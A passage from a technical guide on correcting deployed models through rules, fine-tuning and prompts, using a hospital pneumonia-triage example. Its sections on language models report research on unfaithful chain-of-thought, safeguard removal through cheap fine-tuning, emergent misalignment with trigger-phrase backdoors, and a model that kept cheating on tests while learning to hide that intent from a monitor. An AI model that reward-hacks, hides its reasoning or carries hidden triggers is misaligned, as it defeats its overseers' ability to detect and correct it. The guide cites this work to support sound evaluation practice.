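0.08\times0.25+0.92\times0.86=0.811
$$

to

$$
0.08\times0.90+0.92\times0.85=0.854 .
$$

The gain looks small because the rule covers few people. If the score for applicants outside the rule were plain accuracy, the model would follow the rule in 520 more cases per 10,000 applicants and make 92 more mistakes on those the rule doesn't cover.

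When FROTE decides whether to keep a batch, however, it gives both parts equal weight. Alkan and colleagues chose this because the program has no information about how often future cases will fall under a rule. With equal weights, the same change raises the score from (0.25 + 0.86)/2 = 0.555 to (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875.

Equal weights can favor a model that performs much worse outside the covered cases. With agreement at 90%, the score elsewhere could fall from 0.86 to 0.75 and the equally weighted total would still rise from 0.555 to 0.825. With the true weights, the total would fall from 0.811 to 0.762. At this level of agreement, the total rises under equal weights if the score elsewhere stays above 0.21, but under the true weights that score must stay above about 0.80. A user who knows how common the covered cases are should base the weights on that figure, or set a minimum for performance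 elsewhere.

FROTE also calculates the score on its own training data, including the artificial rows it has accepted. A model can do well on those rows without having learned the rule properly. A hospital should make the decision on real records kept out of training.

### Experiments with FROTE

Alkan and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets of 569 to 45,222 records each. They used logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

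A program generated all the rules. It extracted rules from a trained model, then reversed a comparison in each one, changed the value, and added a condition from another rule. It kept those that covered between 5% and 25% of the data. These edits are probably more drastic and less sensible than an expert's would be. The experiments therefore show whether a model can follow a changed rule, not whether following experts' rules makes it more accurate.

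Adding rows helped beyond relabelling the existing ones, especially when the training data contained few or no covered records, since relabelling can't help when there are none to relabel. But the average gains were small. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and model, with base rows selected at random, they ranged from 0.000 to 0.056, and 14 of them were below 0.01. Alkan and colleagues describe these as gains over the initial dataset, which in most experiments they had already relabelled. The results also varied widely, and the largest gain had a standard deviation of 0.096.

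An overall score can hide a large change in the cases a rule covers. Agreement with the rules rose most for logistic regression on a wine quality dataset, by 0.354, while the F1 score on cases outside the rules fell by 0.023. The expert who asked for the change would care more about the rise in agreement.

Logistic regression generally needed more new rows than the other two models. On a dataset about cars, FROTE added rows equal to 22.7% of the data for logistic regression but only 0.1% for the others. As with counterexamples, the number of rows needed depends on the type of model, which the user can't see. Compared with selecting base rows at random, selecting them near the model's decision boundary usually reduced the number of rows added but did not clearly improve the score.

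The comparison with the overlay used three rules at a time and the three datasets with only two classes. The table shows the average change in the overall score.

| Data | Model | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer | LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
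| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushrooms | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushrooms | LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |
| Income | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| Income | Random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| Income | LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

FROTE beat the overlay in eight of nine comparisons. The soft overlay did better on the income data with a random forest, although Alkan and colleagues say that FROTE won on every dataset. Some of FROTE's advantage probably came from relabelling. On the breast cancer data, it gained 0.041 with a random forest here, whereas adding random rows to relabelled data gained nothing on average in the experiments above. The two set-ups also differed in other ways.

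The hard overlay performed poorly even though it is supposed to enforce the rules. With a random forest on the breast cancer data, agreement with the rules rose by 0.071, but the F1 score on all other records fell by 0.299. Alkan and colleagues conclude that the rules were too far from what the model had learned. The way the overlay interprets an edit may also have contributed. If an expert changes "if age > 30, then approve" to "if age < 26, then approve", the hard overlay rejects everyone over 30, because they satisfy only the old clause. FROTE treats the new rule as an addition and leaves the over-30s alone, and the test scores them by their original labels. Since the program had reversed a comparison in every rule, this could have happened often. The test therefore provides little evidence about small edits such as lowering an age limit.

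FROTE kept its advantage over relabelling with up to 20 rules. But Alkan and colleagues report that if too many rows are added, the loss of performance elsewhere outweighs the better agreement with the rules. How many is too many depends on the model and the data. They attribute the loss to overlap between the classes and to too many examples of one class in the other's region. In the loan case, a few hundred artificial approvals might move the age limit as intended, while several thousand could lead the model to approve 25-year-olds as well.

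Alkan and colleagues also simulated a wrong rule, using a single rule that the test data did not follow. They labelled the new rows according to it with a probability of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. On the mushroom data, accuracy on the rows the rule covered rose by 0.249 when the probability was 0.8 and by 0.173 when it was 1. The wine quality data showed a similar pattern, but the overall score fell slightly at every setting. The variation between runs was larger than these differences, so the results give only weak support for applying a doubtful rule with a probability below 1.

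### Later systems

Some of the same researchers built AIMEE, a tool that lets users explore a model through rules and edit those rules, then prepares new training data. *AIMEE* (2022) presents it as a way to update a model after regulations change, before any data reflect the change. A later paper, *AIMEE* (2023), reports two studies with 23 participants in total, who interpreted the rules correctly. The studies focused on people who develop AI models, so they don't show how well a loan officer or a doctor would use the tool.

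*RuleEdit*, by Lee and Teo, shows an expert what an edit will do before it takes effect, which neither the overlay nor FROTE does. Its model rates the arm movements of people recovering from a stroke, and users adjust the thresholds in simple rules about those movements. The system leaves the neural network unchanged and averages the network's probabilities with those from three rules, so the network has a quarter of the weight. If the network gives a rating a probability of 0.70 and the rules give it 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the average is 0.40. This method needs only the model's probabilities, and a single rule can't override everything else the way a hard constraint does.

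In a study with 21 health professionals and students, seeing the predicted effects of an edit raised the improvement on the patient in question from 11.50% to 36.38%. But when Lee and Teo pooled the edits and applied them to all patients, performance sometimes fell. An expert looking at one patient may choose a threshold that improves the prediction for that patient but worsens predictions for others, so the hospital should calculate the effect of every rule on all the records it covers.

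An expert may find it easier to correct several answers than to state the rule behind them. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a language model turns the corrections into a small program. If there are at least six different corrected values, the system withholds 30% of them. It allows up to four attempts and accepts a program only if it reproduces at least 90% of the values used to write it and at least 90% of those withheld. With ten corrections, three are withheld and the program must reproduce all ten. With 20, six are withheld and the program can miss only one of the other 14. The test protects against a rule that merely memorises the corrections, although a poor rule could still pass by luck when only three values are withheld. The experiment used reference answers in place of experts' corrections.

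Conditions on features such as age are of little use for text. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) lets users write rules in ordinary language, for example that a review with two stars is negative. One part of the system decides whether a rule applies to a text, and another uses the rule to change the prediction. Adding one to seven rules raised accuracy by about one to four points on parts of a collection of reviews, and it could take as many as 100 labelled examples to match the effect of a small set of rules. The model must first learn to follow such rules from artificial examples, so a customer can't add them to a finished classifier that wasn't built to use them.

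Someone who owns the model can make the rules part of it, though this replaces an opaque model instead of correcting it. Esposito and colleagues point out that an edit to a decision tree can take effect immediately because the tree is both the model and its explanation. Chen and colleagues extend this to neural networks by converting each condition in an edited tree into a pair of artificial neurons. Training can then adjust either the thresholds alone or the whole structure, and the user can lock any threshold that must not change.

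Replacement is worth considering when the experts' rules cover most of the task. In a tic-tac-toe experiment with only 5% of the data, Nair's method had a median accuracy of 59% without rules and 100% with all eight winning patterns. Adding experts' rules made little difference to accuracy on 1,783 intensive-care admissions with suspected sepsis, where the experts knew far less than the full answer.

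### When to patch and when to retrain

A patch is better when the change is urgent. If a new lending limit takes effect on Monday, the lender can't wait for applications decided under the new policy to retrain on. An overlay needs only the rule and usually one extra query for each affected decision. A patch is also the only choice for a customer who can query the model but can't have it retrained.

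Patches become harder to manage as they accumulate. Each new rule may conflict with an earlier one. The overlay returns the first edit that changes the answer as intended, so the order of the rules can decide the outcome. The extra queries also slow decisions, which Alkan and colleagues consider a problem in finance and spam detection. Retraining puts the correction into the model itself, but it can also improve or worsen the model's answers in similar cases the rule doesn't mention.

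Daly and colleagues suggest using the gap between soft and hard constraints to decide when to retrain. If the two give the same answer, changing the feature named in the rule is enough to make the model's output match the rule. If they often differ, the model has not learned what the rule expresses. Suppose the lender's rule affects 800 applications a month. If the soft and hard answers differ for 40 of them, the lender could review those by hand. If they differ for 320, retraining is probably worth the cost. Daly and colleagues propose no threshold, so a lender would have to set one based on the cost of a wrong decision. Differing answers can also mean that the rule is too broad, as with the applicant who had missed payments, so someone should read a sample of the cases before deciding.

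The hospital needs both for its asthma rule. A hard constraint can protect patients while the hospital collects records or makes new rows, since a soft constraint can't make asthma count as a risk. The hospital can leave the overlay in place after retraining. The overlay only changes predictions that break the rule, so the number of changes shows how much of the correction the model hasn't learned. If the rule is a legal or safety requirement, the hard constraint should stay permanently, because even a retrained model that follows the rule in 90% of cases would break it for 80 of every 800 people the rule covers.

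## Language models reached only through a provider's interface

A hospital could also give the triage task to a commercial language model. It would send the patient's written notes to the provider and get back a risk rating with a sentence or two explaining it. The provider keeps the weights on its own servers. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on the customer's data. This is the restricted form of retraining access, in which the hospital can only add examples.

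The model can write a reason for its rating without an explainer, but that reason may have had no effect on the rating. The hospital therefore still has to test the reason before correcting it.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

Providers accept up to three kinds of training data. The simplest is examples, which are prompts paired with the answers the customer wants. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* all list models that customers can tune this way.

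In preference tuning, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* both recommend the method for subjective judgments. Google advises customers to train the model on the preferred answers as ordinary examples before preference tuning.

Tuning a model on graded outputs requires no example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores the first model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the same cycle. AWS allows up to 20,000 prompts, according to its *Fine-tune Amazon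 Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*.

The table shows Google's models as of November 2026, AWS's as of July for examples and April for graded outputs, and Microsoft's as of May.

| Training data | Google | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions, and four models with public weights | Amazon's Nova models, Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3, Claude 3 Haiku |
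| Preferences | Some Gemini models, text only | GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models | |
| Graded outputs | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash | o4-mini, and GPT-5 with restricted access | Nova 2 Lite |

Most of these models are small or ageing. None of the lists includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or a recent Claude model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) already listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model available for fine-tuning.

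OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't start new jobs. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and every model tuned from them on 14 January 2027. A customer who finished tuning one on 1 December 2026 would have 44 days to use it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for o4-mini, the only model OpenAI tuned with graders. Microsoft has its own schedule and extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

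A correction can therefore disappear along with the model it was made for. AWS also restricts customisation once a base model enters its "Legacy" period. The hospital should keep its training file and the cases that exposed the fault, so it can check the next model for the same fault and tune that model if necessary.

The customer can query the tuned model but does not receive its weights. Google puts the model at an address in the customer's project and, from Gemini 3 onwards, charges 1.5 times the base model's price to use it. Microsoft reports the training error and the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted correctly. It also lets the customer deploy any of the last three checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each pass through the data. Customers can set the number of passes and a seed, a number that makes a training run nearly repeatable.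 The hospital can use the same seed to train two versions on files that differ only in the correction, then compare them.

Microsoft tunes its models with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large table of weights W as it was and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$
W' = W + BA .
$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. But the model uses W′ for every prompt, so a small correction about pneumonia can also affect its answers to other questions.

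### Stated reasons and measured reasons

LIME and similar explainers measure how a model's output changes when its input changes. When a language model states a reason for its answer, that reason is more output, which the model generates one token at a time, as it does the answer. Training on people's judgments favours reasons that readers find convincing, whether or not they match what caused the answer.

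Each token a language model generates depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before the rating, known as chain of thought, can therefore influence the rating, but a reason written afterward can't.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a cue unrelated to the right answer. In one version, the answer to every sample question in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 points. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed for answers that followed the cue, only one mentioned it.

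Those models are obsolete, and newer ones write much longer chains of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at the cases where the hint switched the model to the hinted answer. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Rewarding a model for correct answers made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

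If ward codes changed 100 of the hospital's ratings and the model mentioned them as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, 75 of its explanations would leave out the ward. Clinicians could not tell from those 75 explanations that the ward had affected the rating, so they would not know to correct it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions without planting a cue. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this systematically on 13% of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The hospital could run the same check by asking which of two patients is at greater risk, then asking again with their order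 swapped.

Other results are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that Anthropic's hints were too easy, since a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints hard enough that models had to work them out, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used them. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that the reasoning of most leading models was a fairly good but imperfect guide to their behaviour, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more.

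These results are less reassuring for triage. A ward code or a doctor's remark is as easy to use as Anthropic's hints, so a model could rely on one without mentioning it. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, which could omit a cue that appears in the full text.

### Correcting the model through its prompt

The quickest correction is an instruction, such as "Do not take the ward into account" or "Asthma raises the risk from pneumonia." It needs only query access and takes effect on the next request. An instruction can also specify the direction of an effect, which a soft constraint on a rule could not do for asthma.

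Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested instructions of this kind in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They varied the person's age, gender and race across 70 decision scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan, to make 9,450 prompts. They measured how much each attribute changed the probability of a favourable decision from Claude 2. Without further instructions, the model favoured some groups over others in some settings. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or asking it to decide as if it did not know the person's background, greatly reduced these differences and left most decisions similar.

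In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple hiring prompts. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand for only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite the instructions. The bias did not show in the models' reasoning. Karvonen and Marks reduced it by changing the models' internal activations, which a provider's customer can't do.

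The hospital should therefore test an instruction on complete patient notes rather than short summaries. It should also count how many ratings change, because telling the model to ignore the ward may only stop it from mentioning the ward. If the hospital later fine-tunes the model, it needs to use the same instruction in training and in use, because Microsoft warns that a tuned model may perform worse with a different instruction.

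### From a wrong reason to a training file

Suppose the hospital submits these notes: "Woman, 58, pneumonia, severe asthma. Breathing rate 32, blood pressure 88/56. Ward B4." The model replies, "Low risk, because patients with asthma respond well to treatment."

A clinician objects to both the rating and the reason. Before writing a correction, the hospital tests the reason with altered notes. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the hospital submits each version 20 times. The results here are invented:

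| Version of the notes | "Low risk" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 17 |
| Asthma removed | 6 |
| Ward changed to A2 | 8 |
| Day of admission added | 16 |

Removing asthma changes most of the ratings, so the stated reason passes the test. But the explanation is incomplete, because it omits the ward, and changing the ward has almost as large an effect. If the hospital had corrected only the model's use of asthma, the ward would still have affected the ratings.

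The hospital can reuse an answer when only the ward changes, but clinicians have to judge each version in which asthma changes. For two patients, the file might contain:

| Notes | Answer for training |
|---|---|
| 58, severe asthma, breathing 32, blood pressure 88/56, ward B4 | Fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest severe illness, and severe asthma adds to the risk. High risk. |
| The same patient in ward A2 | The same answer |
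| The same patient without asthma | Fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest severe illness. High risk. |
| 34, no asthma, breathing 20, blood pressure 118/74, ward B4 | Breathing and blood pressure are near normal. Low risk. |
| The same patient with mild asthma | Mild asthma raises the risk slightly, but breathing and blood pressure are near normal. Low risk. |
| The same patient with severe asthma | Breathing and blood pressure are near normal, but severe asthma makes sudden deterioration more likely. High risk. |
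| The same patient with severe asthma in ward A2 | The same answer as in ward B4 |

The version with mild asthma is there so that the model doesn't learn to rate every patient with asthma as high risk. Each answer gives the reason before the rating, so the rating can depend on that reason.

These seven rows are too few. Microsoft refuses files with fewer than ten examples, recommends starting with 50 good ones, and considers hundreds or thousands best. With seven versions of each of 30 patients' notes, the hospital would have 210 examples. It should keep all versions of a patient's note together when it sets some examples aside for testing, because otherwise the test would contain near-copies of the training notes.

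The drawback of putting reasons in the file is that most of the training goes into their wording, because supervised fine-tuning normally gives every token of the answer equal weight. If an answer has 25 tokens and only one decides the rating, a model that gets only that token wrong still has a token accuracy of 96%, so the hospital has to count correct ratings itself.

The training file also has to suit the provider's service. For Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud advised turning off the model's separate thinking, or setting it to its lowest level, after tuning on examples, because the model learns to answer without it. The corrected reasons therefore have to appear in the answers. Microsoft's format can include a whole conversation and exclude some of the model's replies from training. A hospital could use this to show a wrong reply, the clinician's objection and a corrected reply, and train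 only on the last. But that would teach the model to change its answer when someone objects, and nobody would object once the model was in use.

The same notes can also serve as preference data, with the clinician's answer marked as better than the model's original one. Direct preference optimization, the method that OpenAI and Microsoft offer, minimises

$$
-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)}\right]\right).
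$$

Here a⁺ is the better answer and a⁻ the worse one, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π₀ is that probability before tuning. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the tuning keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. If the two answers contain the same rating and differ only in their reasons, the model learns from the pair which reason to write but little about which rating to give.

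A program could grade each output by giving it one point when its rating matches the clinician's. AWS offers rule-based graders like this for objective tasks and AI judges for subjective ones. Including two versions of each patient, one for each ward, would penalise a model that changed its rating with the ward.

### Training on varied cues and corrected reasons

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested the first kind of row, where an irrelevant cue changes and the answer stays the same, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions without a cue and saved its reasoning and answers. They then added a cue to each question, such as the user's own guess, and fine-tuned the model to give the saved responses. Training on one type of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks the model had not trained on. It also reduced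 the effect of other types of cue by an average of 37%.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with a version that makes the model's internal activations, not just its answers, similar with and without the cue. Both versions were equally good at stopping the model from agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, so a customer who can only supply training pairs loses little, at least for that fault.

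The method saves work because nobody has to write the answers. But it can only teach the model to ignore something, so it would suit the ward example but not the asthma one.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested written reasons in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They built training sets in which an irrelevant property, such as the length of a sentence or the use of the present tense, went with the label. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on labels alone and another on labels with written explanations, then tested both on data without the spurious link. Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy on all four tasks:

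| Task | Accuracy saved by training on explanations |
|---|---|
| Choosing the more sensible of two sentences | 1.2 points |
| Judging whether a claim is true | 9.1 points |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 15.4 points |
| Detecting offensive posts | 6.5 points |

Model-written explanations also worked well, which makes the method cheaper. The gains were larger for larger models, but all the models are now old. The explanations gave a good reason for the right answer and did not have to name the spurious property, so a user could try the method without knowing what the model was relying on. Ludan and colleagues measured predictions and not just the quality of the explanations, so their results show that the training changed which features the models used.

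A more recent technique is useful when the customer can't remove a spurious feature from the training data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when the model is in use. One test used restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned the ambience had a high rating, and the training prompts told the model to rate such reviews higher. Without that instruction, the trained model relied on ambience less than one trained on the same reviews with ordinary prompts. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, so training builds it less into the model's general behaviour.

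A hospital that had to train a model on its old pneumonia records could try adding "Treat asthma as a sign of low risk" only to the prompts made from those records. This might limit the harm, but it would not teach the model that asthma raises the risk.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Correcting one behaviour can change others. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

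Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a broader effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praise for violent dictators or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with public weights.

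In two control experiments, the model did not become misaligned when it was trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code with user requests that said it was for a security class. The effect therefore came from the combination of flawed code and an unsuspecting user, which suggests that the model learned something general about how to treat people. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues included flaws in the training code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The tuned model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a customer who didn't know the phrase would have seen nothing wrong.

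Training on bad medical advice can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tuned models on such advice, along with risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the tuned models' answers to general questions were misaligned. The researchers also produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest change that low-rank adaptation allows.

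The hospital's old records deserve caution for this reason. A training file that used the good outcomes of seriously ill asthma patients as answers would teach the model to call dangerous symptoms low risk, which resembles bad medical advice. No experiment has tested these records, so we can only guess whether they would have a similar effect. Using clinicians' judgments as the answers avoids the problem.

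Harmless training data can also have unexpected effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A hospital that trained a model on notes from a single ward, or in one doctor's style, could likewise teach it more than the intended correction.

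Further training may reverse the damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's behaviour by training it on a few hundred good examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem in advance by using training prompts that included an instruction to behave maliciously. A customer has enough access to use either remedy, but has to know that there is a problem.

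### Better reasons without better decisions

After tuning, a model may write the reasons that clinicians wanted and still rate patients as it did before. To find out, the hospital has to count changed ratings and stated reasons separately. Suppose it changes the ward in 200 sets of notes before and after tuning:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that changed with the ward | 60 | 56 |
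| Changed ratings whose reasons mentioned the ward | 45 | 2 |

The model still relies on the ward almost as often as before, but someone reading only its reasons would conclude that the correction had worked. The hospital has therefore lost its easiest way of noticing the problem.

Grading a model's reasoning can change what it writes there without changing its behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. When training penalised these statements, the model learned to leave them out but continued to cheat. Similarly, a grader that took points off for mentioning the ward could teach a model to stop mentioning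 it while still letting it affect the ratings. Grading only the ratings is safer.

The opposite approach is to train a model to admit what influenced it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a model on responses that acknowledged the influence of a cue, then trained it with a grader that rewarded wrong answers if a different kind of cue pointed to them. They counted how often the final model followed a cue without mentioning it:

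| Training before the grader | Followed the cue without mentioning it |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Responses that ignore the cue | 99% |
| Responses that acknowledge the cue | 6% |

In this experiment the model still followed the cues, but it said so in 94% of cases, which would let a reader catch the error. The effect of training it to ignore cues didn't last once a grader rewarded it for following them. That grader was deliberately faulty, but a hospital could build a similar one by accident if it scored ratings against its old records. Google's customers can train a model in the same order as the experiment, first on examples and then with a grader.

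The hospital can also test whether the rating depends on the reason. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. The hospital could keep the notes the same, supply a reason for the opposite rating, and ask the model to complete the answer. If the rating rarely changes, it probably depends only on the notes, and editing the reasons in the training file may improve only the text that clinicians read.

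## Testing whether the retrained model changed as intended

Before ordering a retraining, a hospital should save the old model's outputs on every test record, because the vendor may replace that model. It can then run four tests on the new model that need only queries:

1. Dependence. Alter the feature the clinician rejected, leave the rest of the record as it was, and count how many predictions change.
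2. Accuracy where the feature misleads. Submit records with known outcomes in which the feature is absent or points to the wrong answer, and count the errors.
3. Stability elsewhere. Submit records to which the correction does not apply, and count the predictions that differ from the old model's.
4. Explanations. Explain predictions on fresh records and compare the highlighted features with the correction.

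The clinician objected to the direction of asthma's effect, so in the first test, adding asthma to a record should still change the output, but towards higher risk.

### Dependence that a label count misses

As with the corner and top-row rules, a label can stay the same when one feature changes because other features support the same answer. Suppose the medical evidence adds 1.0 to a model's score, the ward code adds 0.8 and the admitting doctor's name adds 0.8, for a total of 2.6. Reversing the ward code's contribution to −0.8 lowers the score to 1.0, which is still positive, so the label stays the same. Reversing both the ward code's and the doctor's contributions lowers the score to −0.6, and the label changes.

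Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses this arithmetic to explain why counting changed labels failed in an experiment on images with eight planted spurious features. The count detected none of the eight in three of five runs, while measuring how far the score moved detected them all. A user who gets probabilities should therefore compare log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 does not change the label, but it lowers the log odds from 4.6 to 2.9.

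The test also needs a fair comparison, because any large alteration can change the model's output. When Alavi compared suspected features with harmless changes to the pixels, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. Using such placebos as the comparison instead removed the false alarms, although Alavi made that change after seeing the problem. For a hospital tag on an X-ray, the matching placebo would be a different tag from the same hospital.

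### Test sets that break the correlation

As with the pneumonia records, a test set from the same source as the training data shares its misleading pattern. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) show how much such a test set can hide in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using a dataset they built called UrbanCars. Each image has a city car or a country car in front of a background and beside an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. Neither matches in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of images.

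An ordinary network scored 97.6% on a mixture of images like the training data, but 28.4% on images where both cues were misleading. A test set of 10,000 images from the same source as the training data would contain about 25 of those, so this failure would add only about 18 errors. Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy on such images to 90.8% but scored 96.7% on the ordinary mixture, so someone comparing the two models on that test set would have kept the ordinary network.

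A balanced test set breaks the correlation by making the feature agree with the label half the time, as in the UrbanCars test images. A reversed one makes it disagree most of the time. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports tests in which a label and a spurious attribute went together in up to 98% of training cases but only 5% of test cases. On handwritten digits, correction methods raised a score for ranking positive cases above negative ones by roughly 5 to 10 points when the training figure was 95%, but brought no substantial gain when it was 85% or less. A hospital whose ward codes only loosely track risk should therefore expect a small improvement even from a good correction. A model that has learned to use the feature backwards will do well on a reversed set, a flaw that a balanced set doesn't have.

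The hospital can find real records where predicting from the ward gives the wrong answer, such as those of high-risk patients outside ward B4, or it can alter the ward in other records. Real cases are better evidence because everything else that goes with the ward, such as the doctor's name, differs too. Altered records are easier to collect, but they depend on the clinician's judgment that the right answer stays the same. Either way, the hospital must keep these test records out of training.

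### Worst-group accuracy

To stop common cases from hiding rare ones, researchers divide the test set into groups by label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy:

$$
\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{records in group } g}.
$$

For the ward code, there are four groups: high-risk patients in B4, high-risk patients elsewhere, low-risk patients in B4 and low-risk patients elsewhere. The group with the lowest accuracy is often small, which makes the estimate uncertain. If a model gets 30 of 40 records right, its accuracy is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 86%.

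With two spurious features, the lowest accuracy usually comes from the cases where both mislead. Li and colleagues point out that it is therefore a poor measure of each feature's separate effect. They instead report how far accuracy falls below its level on the ordinary mixture when only the background misleads, only the object misleads, or both do. For the ordinary network, these gaps were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points.

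### The F1 score of an explanation

The fourth test needs a number for how well an explanation matches what people consider relevant. Precision is the share of highlighted features that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant features that the explanation highlights. The F1 score combines them:

$$
F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.
$$

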